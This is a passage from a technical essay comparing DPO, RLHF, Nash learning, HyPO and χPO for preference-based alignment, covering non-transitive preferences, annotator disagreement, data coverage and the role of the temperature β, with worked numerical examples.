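So the matching claim survives a failure of Bradley–Terry and the optimality claim does not. A developer who swaps DPO for a reward model and PPO, keeping the labels with ten times as many A–B comparisons, gets the same rewards and, if the optimisation succeeds, the same policy with 97% on A. (If the policy class is too small, pair counts can also affect DPO when Bradley–Terry is true, and there the two methods may part.)

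### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons from the trained model and train again, so the policy influences its own future data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies this loop using two parameters, λ and α. In each round, a share λ of the sampled answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed base policy.

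Take the 70% cycle, a uniform base policy and a uniform fixed source, and suppose that the current policy slightly favours A. More of the new pairs now contain A. C usually wins against A and B usually loses, so the next round raises C. A policy that favours C produces data that raise B, and one that favours B produces data that raise A again. In the notation used here, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that these swings don't die out if

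α² + (16/3) a² λ²/β² > 1,

where a is how far each win rate exceeds one half, here 0.2. With a fixed reference (α = 0) and β = 0.1, it takes only about 22% of answers from the current policy to set off lasting oscillation. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference (α = 1), any share above zero is enough.

The study also gives a condition that guarantees repeated DPO will converge, but the condition is very strict. In the same example, with α = 0 and β = 0.1, the share of fresh answers would have to stay below about 0.3%. The threshold in practice is probably much closer to the earlier figure than to 0.3%, because the guarantee has to cover every possible starting policy and set of preferences.

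Even when the preferences follow a ranking, with win rates that never shrink as the distance in rank grows, repeated DPO with α = 1 ends with a policy that always gives the top answer. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition. In their case, the policy ends up there because each round adds the reward gap divided by β to the margin, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. With α below 1, the margin settles at the base policy's margin plus the reward gap divided by β(1 − α), so setting α = 0.9 eventually has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

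The study tested these predictions in simulations built on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. On sets of four answers with cyclic preferences, DPO's oscillations grew as β fell and as λ rose, while α made little difference. On sets with a strong ranking, the policy concentrated on one answer mainly because β was low, and a higher λ slightly reduced this concentration. Each simulated policy was a list of four probabilities, so the simulations test the theory but don't measure how large the effects are in a language model.

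### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose that in the mixed population, 90% of people give A a reward 0.5 higher than B, and the other 10% give B a reward 5 higher than A. Each person follows Bradley–Terry with their own rewards. The majority choose A 62% of the time and the minority choose it 0.7% of the time, so about 56% of the labels go to A. However, the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.05, which slightly favours B.

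With only two answers, a single reward fits the pooled labels perfectly if it scores A about 0.24 higher than the other answer. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, DPO and RLHF both give A a probability of 0.92. The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty gives A a probability of 0.38.

The logistic function causes the discrepancy because it flattens out for large gaps. If the minority favoured B by 50 instead of 5, the average gap would move from −0.05 to −4.55, but A's share of the labels would only fall from 56.1% to 56.0%. The same labels could also come from a population in which everyone mildly favours A.

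Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no algorithm can always rank answers correctly by average utility without data on who made each choice, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They call this missing information "hidden context", a term that also covers the instructions an annotator was following.

They then show that if every pair is equally common, the rewards fitted to pooled preferences rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against all the answers. This follows from the equation for the cycle. With equal weights, an answer's total win rate equals the sum of σ(r_k − r_j) over j. That sum rises with r_k, so an answer with a higher total win rate always has a higher reward.

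Borda count can override a majority. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A wins a majority against each rival, but B has the higher average win rate and so receives the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count can misrank answers by average utility even when the majority in every pair prefers the answer with the higher average utility.

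The paper's example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant is trained to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

Average reward may not always be the right standard. A reward gap of 5 means that someone chooses B 99.3% of the time, and people can be that consistent about something trivial. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even when people disagree, the fitted rewards put the answers in the right order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions. The order can be wrong when a group cares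 especially about particular answers, as in the grant example.

### Signs of the problem in real data

To look for hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the reward model's single score for each answer with a distribution of scores. They trained the model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons in which annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The statistic r² measures how much of the variation in scores depends on the answer itself, and the rest is due to hidden context.

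With normally distributed scores, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. A version with a more flexible distribution gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These values depend heavily on the chosen distribution, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of real choices violates Bradley–Terry. The more reliable finding is that r² fell under both distributions when the two sets were combined.

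Pooling also affected which answers scored highly. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired each prompt with one harmful and one safe answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer on 3.7% of the prompts, and one trained on the combined labels did so on 25.1%. With the flexible version, scoring each answer by a low quantile of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment tested only reward models and didn't train chatbots on their scores.

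Cycles are harder to detect. If three answers are equally good and each pair gets one label, the answers will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of labels are cyclic. Telling a real cycle from chance requires several labels for each pair among the same three answers, which most preference datasets lack.

The HelpSteer simulations show that conflicting criteria can produce cycles, but they provide little evidence of how often people's overall judgements do. Of 7,497 sets of four answers, 118 (1.6%) contained a cycle, and about a third failed the condition that win rates never shrink as the distance in rank grows. However, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* built the win rates by picking one of the five qualities at random for each pair and converting the difference in scores into a probability, a procedure that itself creates inconsistencies.

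### How much average utility a method can lose

The mixed population loses little on average, since B was ahead by only 0.05. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this loss can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume the person picks one answer over another with probability σ(s × the difference in utility), where s describes how consistently people choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the temperature.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, given unlimited comparisons.

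If each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many answers. For s = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can end up with 40% of the achievable utility. The proof uses a population much like the mixed one above. A small minority values one answer at 1, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes every pair splits 50 to 50, and nothing in the labels reveals which answer is the valuable one.

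DPO and RLHF do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on KL divergence, their distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s.

The exponential case combines unbalanced sampling with a restrictive reference policy. In a small example of the same construction with s = 5, 97% of people have utility 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and the other 3% have utility 1 for B and 0 for A and C. A beats B in 71% of comparisons and has a higher average utility, 0.19 against 0.03. But nearly everyone prefers C to both, and B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C while A wins only 3.2%. If C is about 150 times as common in the data as either A or B, the comparisons with C dominate the fit, and B gets a higher reward than A.

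This would do no harm if the policy could give C. Suppose, though, that the reference policy almost never gives C, and the KL limit is loose enough to allow any mixture of A and B but too tight to reach C. RLHF then puts nearly all the probability on B, which lowers average utility by a factor of six. Gölz and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in their setting, so DPO has the same result.

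For a language model, the data would have to be full of answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives. That could happen when developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers, though the mismatch in the example is extreme. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss is possible when the pairs come from the reference policy itself. Their bounds describe worst cases and do not estimate the loss in an ordinary training run.

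### Nash learning from human feedback

The main alternative does not use rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats alignment as a game between two policies, each optimised to produce the answer that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the regularised version, each policy also incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

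In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third, so any fixed answer wins exactly half its comparisons against the policy. The result is the same whether the pairs are sampled equally or at 10 : 1 : 1, because the equilibrium depends only on each pair's win rate, not on how often the pair occurs. An uneven cycle gives the answers unequal probabilities. For example, if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, the equilibrium probabilities without a KL penalty are 0.29 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.57 for C.

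Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning also attains the minimum distortion given above for s, whatever the sampling, reference policy or KL limit. The equilibrium policy must win at least half its comparisons against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. This requirement rules out the very bad outcomes that DPO and RLHF can produce.

Nash learning doesn't protect the minority in the mixed population. With two answers and no KL penalty, its equilibrium always gives A, because A wins 56% of comparisons, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 still gives B 8% of the time. Nash learning doesn't depend on pair counts or need a ranking, but it still uses only the share of people who prefer each answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

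It also brings back much of the work that DPO eliminated. A developer needs a model that estimates which of two answers people would prefer, rather than one that scores each answer alone, and the policies must generate answers during training for this model to compare. The search for an equilibrium can also cycle, as the repeated rounds of DPO do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this with Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a geometric mixture of itself and the initial policy. The paper proves that the final policy converges in the tabular case, and tests a version for language models on summarizing Reddit posts.

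The simplest approach is to train a policy against itself, but this may be unstable, according to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The paper shows that such self-play is equivalent to an online form of IPO, and adds a stabilising step to each update. It proves that the stabilised method converges with high probability when training adjusts the policy's parameters, which is more realistic than adjusting each answer's probability directly. The paper also tests a more practical version of the method, Nash Prox, on language models.

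For mixed populations, collecting different data may help more than changing the game. Recording which person made each choice would let a developer fit separate rewards to groups and decide openly how to weigh them. Even if annotators are anonymous, linking several comparisons to the same person preserves information that pooled labels lose, although Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and many standard voting rules fail to use it. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying the types of annotator in a population requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

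## Answers that the preference data does not compare

Even if people's preferences follow a single Bradley–Terry reward, the preference pairs may not determine the policy. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers that someone compared, so it does not directly limit the probability of any other answer.

### A policy that DPO allows and RLHF rules out

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a very small example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contains one pair, in which y₁ beats y₂. The DPO loss is then

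log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β).

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(y₂) is zero and π(y₁) is not. The policies (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) both achieve that, but the second gives, 90% of the time, an answer that the reference policy never gives and nobody has judged. RLHF cannot produce the second policy, because its optimum assigns zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference policy.

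Xu and colleagues use the example to prove that the policies reachable by an idealised PPO, one that finds the exact optimum, form a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Their proof that every RLHF optimum also minimises the DPO loss follows the argument in the previous section. The example adds a DPO solution that no reward model could have led to, so the subset is proper.

The second half depends on the reference probability being exactly zero. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward, used as a reward model, minimises the reward-model loss, and RLHF turns that reward back into the same policy. This argument fails only if the implicit reward is infinite, as it is for an answer with some probability under π and none under π_ref. The original derivation of DPO excludes this case by requiring a positive reference probability for every answer. *Correcting the Mythos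 of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) excludes it by assigning such policies an infinite loss. Under either rule, DPO and RLHF have the same set of solutions, provided the models can represent anything.

Xu and colleagues also ran a test with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. They set the best answer to each prompt and generated random preference pairs that covered only some of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one answer not covered by these pairs from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. The reward model also overrated answers that were not covered, but PPO kept the ones the paper highlights at a low probability and found the best answers.

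The paper credits PPO's explicit KL penalty, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation. An answer with probability 0.11 is about as likely as the average of eight answers, and raising its probability to 0.23 can add as little as 0.06 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The counterexample concerns an answer that the reference policy never gives, while this one was only missing from the preference data. When many reward functions fit the labels equally well, the outcome also depends on which one a training run finds.

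### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give the most detailed account of how DPO and RLHF differ on answers that the preference data does not compare. They measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), assuming that developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference policy. If a different model generated the answers, its probabilities should replace π_ref(y|x) in the denominator.

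Global coverage means that a single number C_glo bounds the ratio of a policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, for every prompt, answer and policy under consideration. A tabular policy can assign probability 1 to any answer, so C_glo is then 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. Among the 10^470 possible answers of a hundred tokens, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−470 or less, so C_glo is at least 10^470. C_glo can be much smaller for a network that cannot concentrate its probability on arbitrary answers.

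Local coverage requires the ratio to stay below a number C_κ only for policies near the reference, those with KL(π‖π_ref) of at most κ. Since this condition covers fewer policies, C_κ is never larger than C_glo.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even when the true rewards are bounded and the implicit reward is close to the true one on average over the reference policy's answers. The DPO loss cannot guarantee this closeness, because it depends only on reward gaps. The earlier counterexample was weaker because its unanimous label implied an infinite reward gap and its implicit reward could be arbitrarily wrong.

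Suppose the reference policy covers only y₁ and y₂, and the true rewards are shifted by a constant so that Z = 1. The optimal policy divides all its probability between these two answers. Lowering both implicit rewards by the same small amount e multiplies both probabilities by exp(−e/β), because the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to y₃. The reference policy gives y₃ zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

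With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the rewards moves 9.5% of the probability to y₃, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. The gap between y₁ and y₂ is still exactly right, so the policy predicts every comparison in the data as well as possible. More labels on the same two answers would not reveal the problem. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

### The two regret bounds

The regret of a policy is the difference between the best achievable value of the RLHF objective and the value that the policy achieves. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward over the reference policy's answers. Song and colleagues prove that

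regret of DPO ≤ constant × C_glo √ε,

regret of RLHF ≤ constant × C_κ √ε, with κ = 2R'/β,

where R' is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can output.

Both proofs start by showing that regret is at most the average error in the reward gap between an answer from the best policy and an answer from the trained one. The data limits this error only for pairs drawn from the reference policy. If neither policy gives any answer more than C times as often as the reference does, the average squared error on the new pairs is at most C² times the average squared error on reference pairs. Taking the square root, regret is at most C times the root-mean-square error on reference pairs.

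RLHF can use the smaller coefficient because bounded rewards limit how far its policy can move from the reference policy. The RLHF optimum maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty, and the reference policy has no penalty. The optimum's average reward must therefore exceed the reference's by at least β KL(π‖π_ref). This difference is at most 2R', so the KL divergence is at most 2R'/β.

DPO has no such protection because its implicit reward is a log-probability ratio, which can become extremely large for an answer outside the data. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model gave y₃ an unlimited score, but they point out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores during reinforcement learning. Bounding the implicit reward gaps, as Barla and colleagues' method does, can give a DPO-style method similar protection.

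The positive result for RLHF and the construction in which DPO fails together establish the separation between the two methods. The two upper bounds alone would not prove that DPO is worse, because a method can work well even when its bound is loose. The construction shows that at least one policy consistent with the data is bad, but not that training will find it.

### When the reference probability is small but not zero

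A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so a realistic version of the example should replace the zero with a small number. Let π_ref(y₃) be 10⁻⁶, with the rest divided equally between y₁ and y₂. The KL divergence of the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) is now

0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/10⁻⁶) ≈ −0.16 + 12.34 ≈ 12.2 nats.

This is far above the 0.69 nats of the policy (1, 0, 0), but finite. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 1.2, which equals the reward gap between two answers when people prefer one to the other 77% of the time. The loss is therefore moderate rather than infinite as in the theorem, and most of the harm depends on how bad y₃ is.

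RLHF can now also produce such a policy if its reward model scores y₃ too high. For the policy to favour y₃ over y₁ by nine to one, the reward model must score y₃ higher by 15.3β. At β = 1, a gap that large would mean that y₃ almost certainly wins any comparison with y₁. At β = 0.1, the gap is only 1.5, which means that y₃ wins 82% of comparisons. A reward model could easily make an error of that size on an answer absent from the preference data.

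Suppose the reward model's scores must lie between −1 and 1, and it gives y₁ a score of 0, y₂ a score of −1 and y₃, wrongly, a score of 1. RLHF gives y₃ a probability of 0.0004% at β = 1, 4% at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.05. Bounded scores and the KL penalty therefore protect RLHF well at β = 1 but not at all at β = 0.05. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts typical settings of β between 0.01 and 0.1, where this protection weakens or fails.

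The example also shows that local coverage is a rather crude measure. With R' = 1 and β = 1, the KL divergence can be at most 2 nats. A policy within that limit can still give y₃ a probability of 0.18, so C₂ is about 180,000, compared with a C_glo of 1,000,000. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. With β still at 1 and scores between −1 and 1, the exact RLHF optimum gives any answer at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the reference policy does. The general bound is exp(2R'/β). At β = 0.1 this is about 500 million, which is larger than C_glo and so rules out nothing in this example.

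Song and colleagues' construction remains a problem for DPO after this change. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.1, the policy still gives y₃ a probability of 63%, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 8 nats if the other two answers have equal rewards. The reference policy produces y₃ only once in a million answers, so even if the true reward of y₃ is −5, the error on y₃ adds less than 0.0001 to an average squared error of 0.01.

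### How little a rare answer affects the loss

This can happen even when an answer appears in the data. An answer with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴ should appear in about two of 10,000 comparisons, since each comparison contains two sampled answers. In about 14% of datasets of this size, it won't appear at all.

Suppose people reject this answer in 80% of its comparisons, but the policy's implicit reward predicts that it wins 90% of them. This serious error raises the expected loss by 1.36 on each such comparison, but by less than 0.0003 when averaged over all pairs. If the usual reward gap is 1, the average loss on 10,000 held-out pairs varies by about 0.004 from sample to sample, more than ten times that increase.

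The same error, which barely affects the loss, can have a large effect on the policy. If all the other answers have equal rewards, the rare answer's odds against the rest are 10⁻⁴ × 9^(1/β). Its probability is 0.09% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the policy gives this answer essentially every time, even though most people reject it.

Luck in the labels makes this worse. An answer that loses 80% of the time still has a 4% chance of winning if it is compared only twice and must win both, and fitting the labels would then push its reward up without limit. This is unlikely for any one rare answer, but a language model can produce an enormous number of them.

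The reward model in two-stage RLHF gives rare answers the same small weight as DPO does. If it scores one of them wrongly, the policy may start to produce that answer often during reinforcement learning, and the score will stay wrong unless someone collects a new label. Generating answers during training limits the damage only through the KL penalty and any bound on the scores.

### Whether training finds these solutions

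Gradient descent avoids the bad policy in Xu and colleagues' counterexample in the simplest case, where each answer has one adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A training step on the pair raises the score of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 10⁻⁶), the policy moves towards (1, 0, 0), and the probability of y₃ falls.

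In a neural network, a change that favours y₁ over y₂ also changes the scores of other answers, for better or worse. Song and colleagues illustrate the good case with three answers whose rewards depend linearly on two features. If y₂ lies halfway between y₁ and y₃, its reward is the average of theirs, so comparisons of y₁ with y₂ also determine the reward of y₃. (In the paper's printed version, the reward weights make y₃ the worst answer, although the argument requires it to be the best. Exchanging the two weights fixes the example.)

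They also tested this with 100 answers, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 preference pairs drawn only from the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data. In such cases, coverage is better measured by whether the compared answers vary enough in their features. Global coverage in that sense is far more plausible than a bound on the probability of every string.

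The result was less encouraging when the answers shared no features. In a problem with 500 such answers and comparisons of only the first half, Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half. Plain gradient descent on one score per answer, starting from equal scores, should instead lower it. The winners' scores rise by as much as the losers' fall, and exponentiating makes the gains larger than the losses, which leaves less probability for the uncovered answers. The increase therefore presumably comes from some detail of the optimiser or the parameterisation. The experiment shows that minimising the loss doesn't by itself determine what happens to the uncovered answers.

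### HyPO: a KL penalty on the policy's own answers

Song and colleagues' repair, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing KL penalty back to DPO. It minimises

DPO loss + λ KL(π‖π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Each training step uses a batch of preference pairs for the first term. The policy then writes new answers to the prompts, and the algorithm computes log(π/π_ref) for each one and lowers the probability of answers for which this ratio is high. The new answers need no labels or reward scores, so HyPO avoids training a separate reward model, though it does bring back the cost of generating text during training.

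In the three-answer example, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) would produce y₃ in most of its samples. Each y₃ sample has a log ratio of 13.7, so the penalty quickly lowers the probability of y₃. With a very small λ, HyPO selects the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that minimise the DPO loss. That policy is about (1, 0, 0.000002).

A larger λ also moves the policy closer to the reference policy on the covered answers. Minimising the DPO loss already gives those answers the margin that is optimal under the RLHF objective at that β, so the extra penalty makes the margin too small. HyPO therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on uncovered answers but matches RLHF less closely on covered ones.

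Song and colleagues compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each for one pass over the data and repeated every run with three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
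| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The KL values give a sense of scale for the 12 nats in the worked example. These summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's policies differed from the reference by roughly one nat per token. HyPO penalises the KL divergence directly, so it should lower it. The rise in win rates is more informative than the fall in KL. The comparison doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β would have done just as well. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, a possibility their theory doesn't cover.

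A test on general chat gave a smaller improvement. It trained only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

### χ²-regularised preference optimization

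Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty for uncertainty about rewards. Suppose a policy gives y₃ a probability of 0.1 instead of 10⁻⁶ and otherwise follows the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 1.1 nats, although y₃ is 100,000 times as common in its answers as in the data.

A better measure is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own answers, which they write as C^π. In this example it is about 10,000. This average is the χ² divergence from the reference policy, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. To see why it is the right quantity, write the average reward error under π as an average under π_ref in which each answer has the weight π/π_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

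average error under π ≤ √(C^π × average squared error under π_ref).

C^π limits how much less accurate the learned reward can be on the policy's answers than on the answers in the data. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound, because it can be moderate even when the ratio on one answer is enormous.

Their method, χPO, penalises both the χ² and the KL divergence. They keep the KL term because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, and the rearrangement that DPO relies on then fails. With z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the method replaces every log z in the DPO loss with z + log z:

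−log σ(β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l)).

The full version also clips the difference inside σ to a range set by the largest possible reward. For small z, the logarithm dominates and the method behaves like DPO. For large z, the first term dominates, so a higher reward raises the ratio roughly in proportion instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal RLHF policy can give an answer up to exp(R/β) times as often as the reference policy, while the optimal policy under the new penalty can give it at most 1 + R/β times as often, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 500 million and 21.

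This allows a guarantee with a much weaker coverage condition. For any policy π that one would like to match, χPO's average true reward falls short by at most about

√(C^π × log(number of candidate policies) / n),

multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. The data needs to cover only this one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. To get the best rate, however, a developer must choose β using C^π, which is unknown in practice. The guarantee also compares average reward without subtracting a KL penalty, so it is not a claim about matching the RLHF optimum.

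Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ each with probability 1/(2n), and a₃ otherwise. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The learner is given that either a₁ or a₂ has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but not which. With a probability of about 14%, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, and the learner may then choose a₂. It cannot identify a₁ as the best answer, but it should at least identify a₀ as a good one.

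For n = 10,000 and a learner that wrongly favours a₂, the two methods give these results:

| | Probability of a₂ | Probability of a₀ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.005% | 50% | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 98% | 0.49 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 96% | 0.48 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 0.16 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.50 |

At β = 0.05, the guess about a₂ leads DPO to a policy worse than the reference. At β = 0.1, DPO does slightly better than χPO, so choosing β carefully would be enough in this small example. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO improves more slowly than χPO as the amount of data grows, whatever the value of β.

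Their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries shows a similar pattern. At β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, a standard setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO won 50.6% after one pass, while DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. χPO's main benefit here is that it tolerates poor settings better, since the two methods' best results were almost the same. The same β also doesn't constrain both methods equally, because χPO adds a second penalty.

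The stronger penalty also limits rare answers that are excellent. χPO penalizes a justified high reward as much as a mistaken one, so with a fixed β it produces such answers less often than RLHF would with the correct reward. This caution is sensible if nobody has compared the answer, but it needlessly limits a good answer that has many reliable labels.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a simpler fix does not give single-policy coverage in general. The fix adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards high probabilities for the reference policy's answers, which is equivalent to the KL(π_ref‖π) penalty that Fisch and colleagues tried. Because the term averages over the reference policy's answers, it barely depends on how often the trained policy gives an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. HyPO's penalty averages over the trained policy's answers instead.

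Once preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, single-policy coverage is not enough for any method to guarantee finding an equilibrium policy. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences that the same data cannot distinguish, although it covers an equilibrium policy in each. Every method remains a fixed distance from equilibrium in at least one of them, even with unlimited comparisons, because knowing that a policy beats every rival also requires information about the rivals' answers.

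### How much data coverage costs

Kim and colleagues show that poor coverage limits every method that learns from a fixed set of pairs, including two-stage RLHF. A better loss function can make training more cautious, but it can't make up for missing comparisons. Their result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and policies that depend linearly on known features. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target policy on those features in the worst case. For some targets, any learner needs at least about C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies.

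Labelling fresh answers from the policy as it improves reduces this problem, because each update can make the next batch more informative. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that, under the KL-regularised objective, any policy whose value is close to the optimum must also cover the optimal policy well. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a policy whose value is 0.1 below the optimum has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9, where 1 is perfect. At β = 0.1 the bound rises to about 500 million, so it guarantees very little at the values of β that developers normally use.

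A method that can collect new data can use weaker coverage assumptions. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) assumes only that some policy in the class, not necessarily the reference policy, covers the answers of all the others. It also proves that its modified online DPO objective has the same optimal policies as an RLHF objective modified in the same way, so the two methods can still match after their objectives change.

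Before training starts, a developer can also choose which answers to compare. Kim and colleagues draw half of the comparisons from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads them over the features as informatively as possible. In their linear setting, two rounds of DPO reach a small error, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target. Calculating the fixed distribution requires a separate optimisation for every prompt and known features, but a language model's features change as it trains. Even with good coverage, DPO may still fail if the network cannot represent the RLHF optimum.

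## The temperature β and a reference policy that favours the worse answer

Even when the labels follow Bradley–Terry and cover every answer, the optimal policy under RLHF can give the worse of two answers more often than the better one. This follows from the formula in the derivation,

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

Here δ* is the margin of the RLHF optimum, δ_ref is the margin of the reference policy, and Δr is the reward gap. If δ_ref is negative enough, δ* is negative too.

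### How small β has to be

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with a reward gap of 1, so people choose the better one 73% of the time. The reference policy gives the better answer only 5% of the time. Then δ_ref is log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94, and the optimum favours the better answer only if β is below 1/2.94 ≈ 0.34.

| β | δ* | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence from reference |
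|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.94 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 0.34 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 2.06 | 89% | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 7.06 | 99.9% | 2.99 |

At β = 0.5, training makes the better answer more than five times as likely, but the policy still gives the worse one 72% of the time. This policy maximizes the RLHF objective. If the better answer has a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, the policy scores 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an even split and −0.50 for always giving the better answer, which scores lower because of the KL penalty. The optimal policy for PPO with a perfect reward model would also give the better answer 28% of the time.

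In general, β must be below Δr/(−δ_ref), so weaker preferences need a smaller β. If only 60% of people chose the better answer, the threshold in this example would fall to 0.14.

A policy can have a negative margin on one pair and still usually answer well. Suppose a reference policy gives a poor stock reply 20% of the time and spreads the other 80% evenly over a thousand good wordings. Each good wording has a probability of 0.08%, so its margin over the stock reply is −5.5. With Δr = 1 and β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum gives a good answer 97% of the time but gives the stock reply more often than any single good wording. Language models can phrase most answers in many ways, so the sign of δ on individual pairs is a poor guide to how good a model's answers are overall.

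### Does DPO match RLHF only with a good reference policy?

Yang and colleagues base a theorem on this formula. They state that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF if and only if

δ_ref > −Δr/β

for every preference pair in the data. In other words, the RLHF optimum must give each preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the two-answer example, the condition holds for β below 0.34 and fails above it. If the theorem is right, DPO at β = 0.5 should therefore end somewhere other than 28%.

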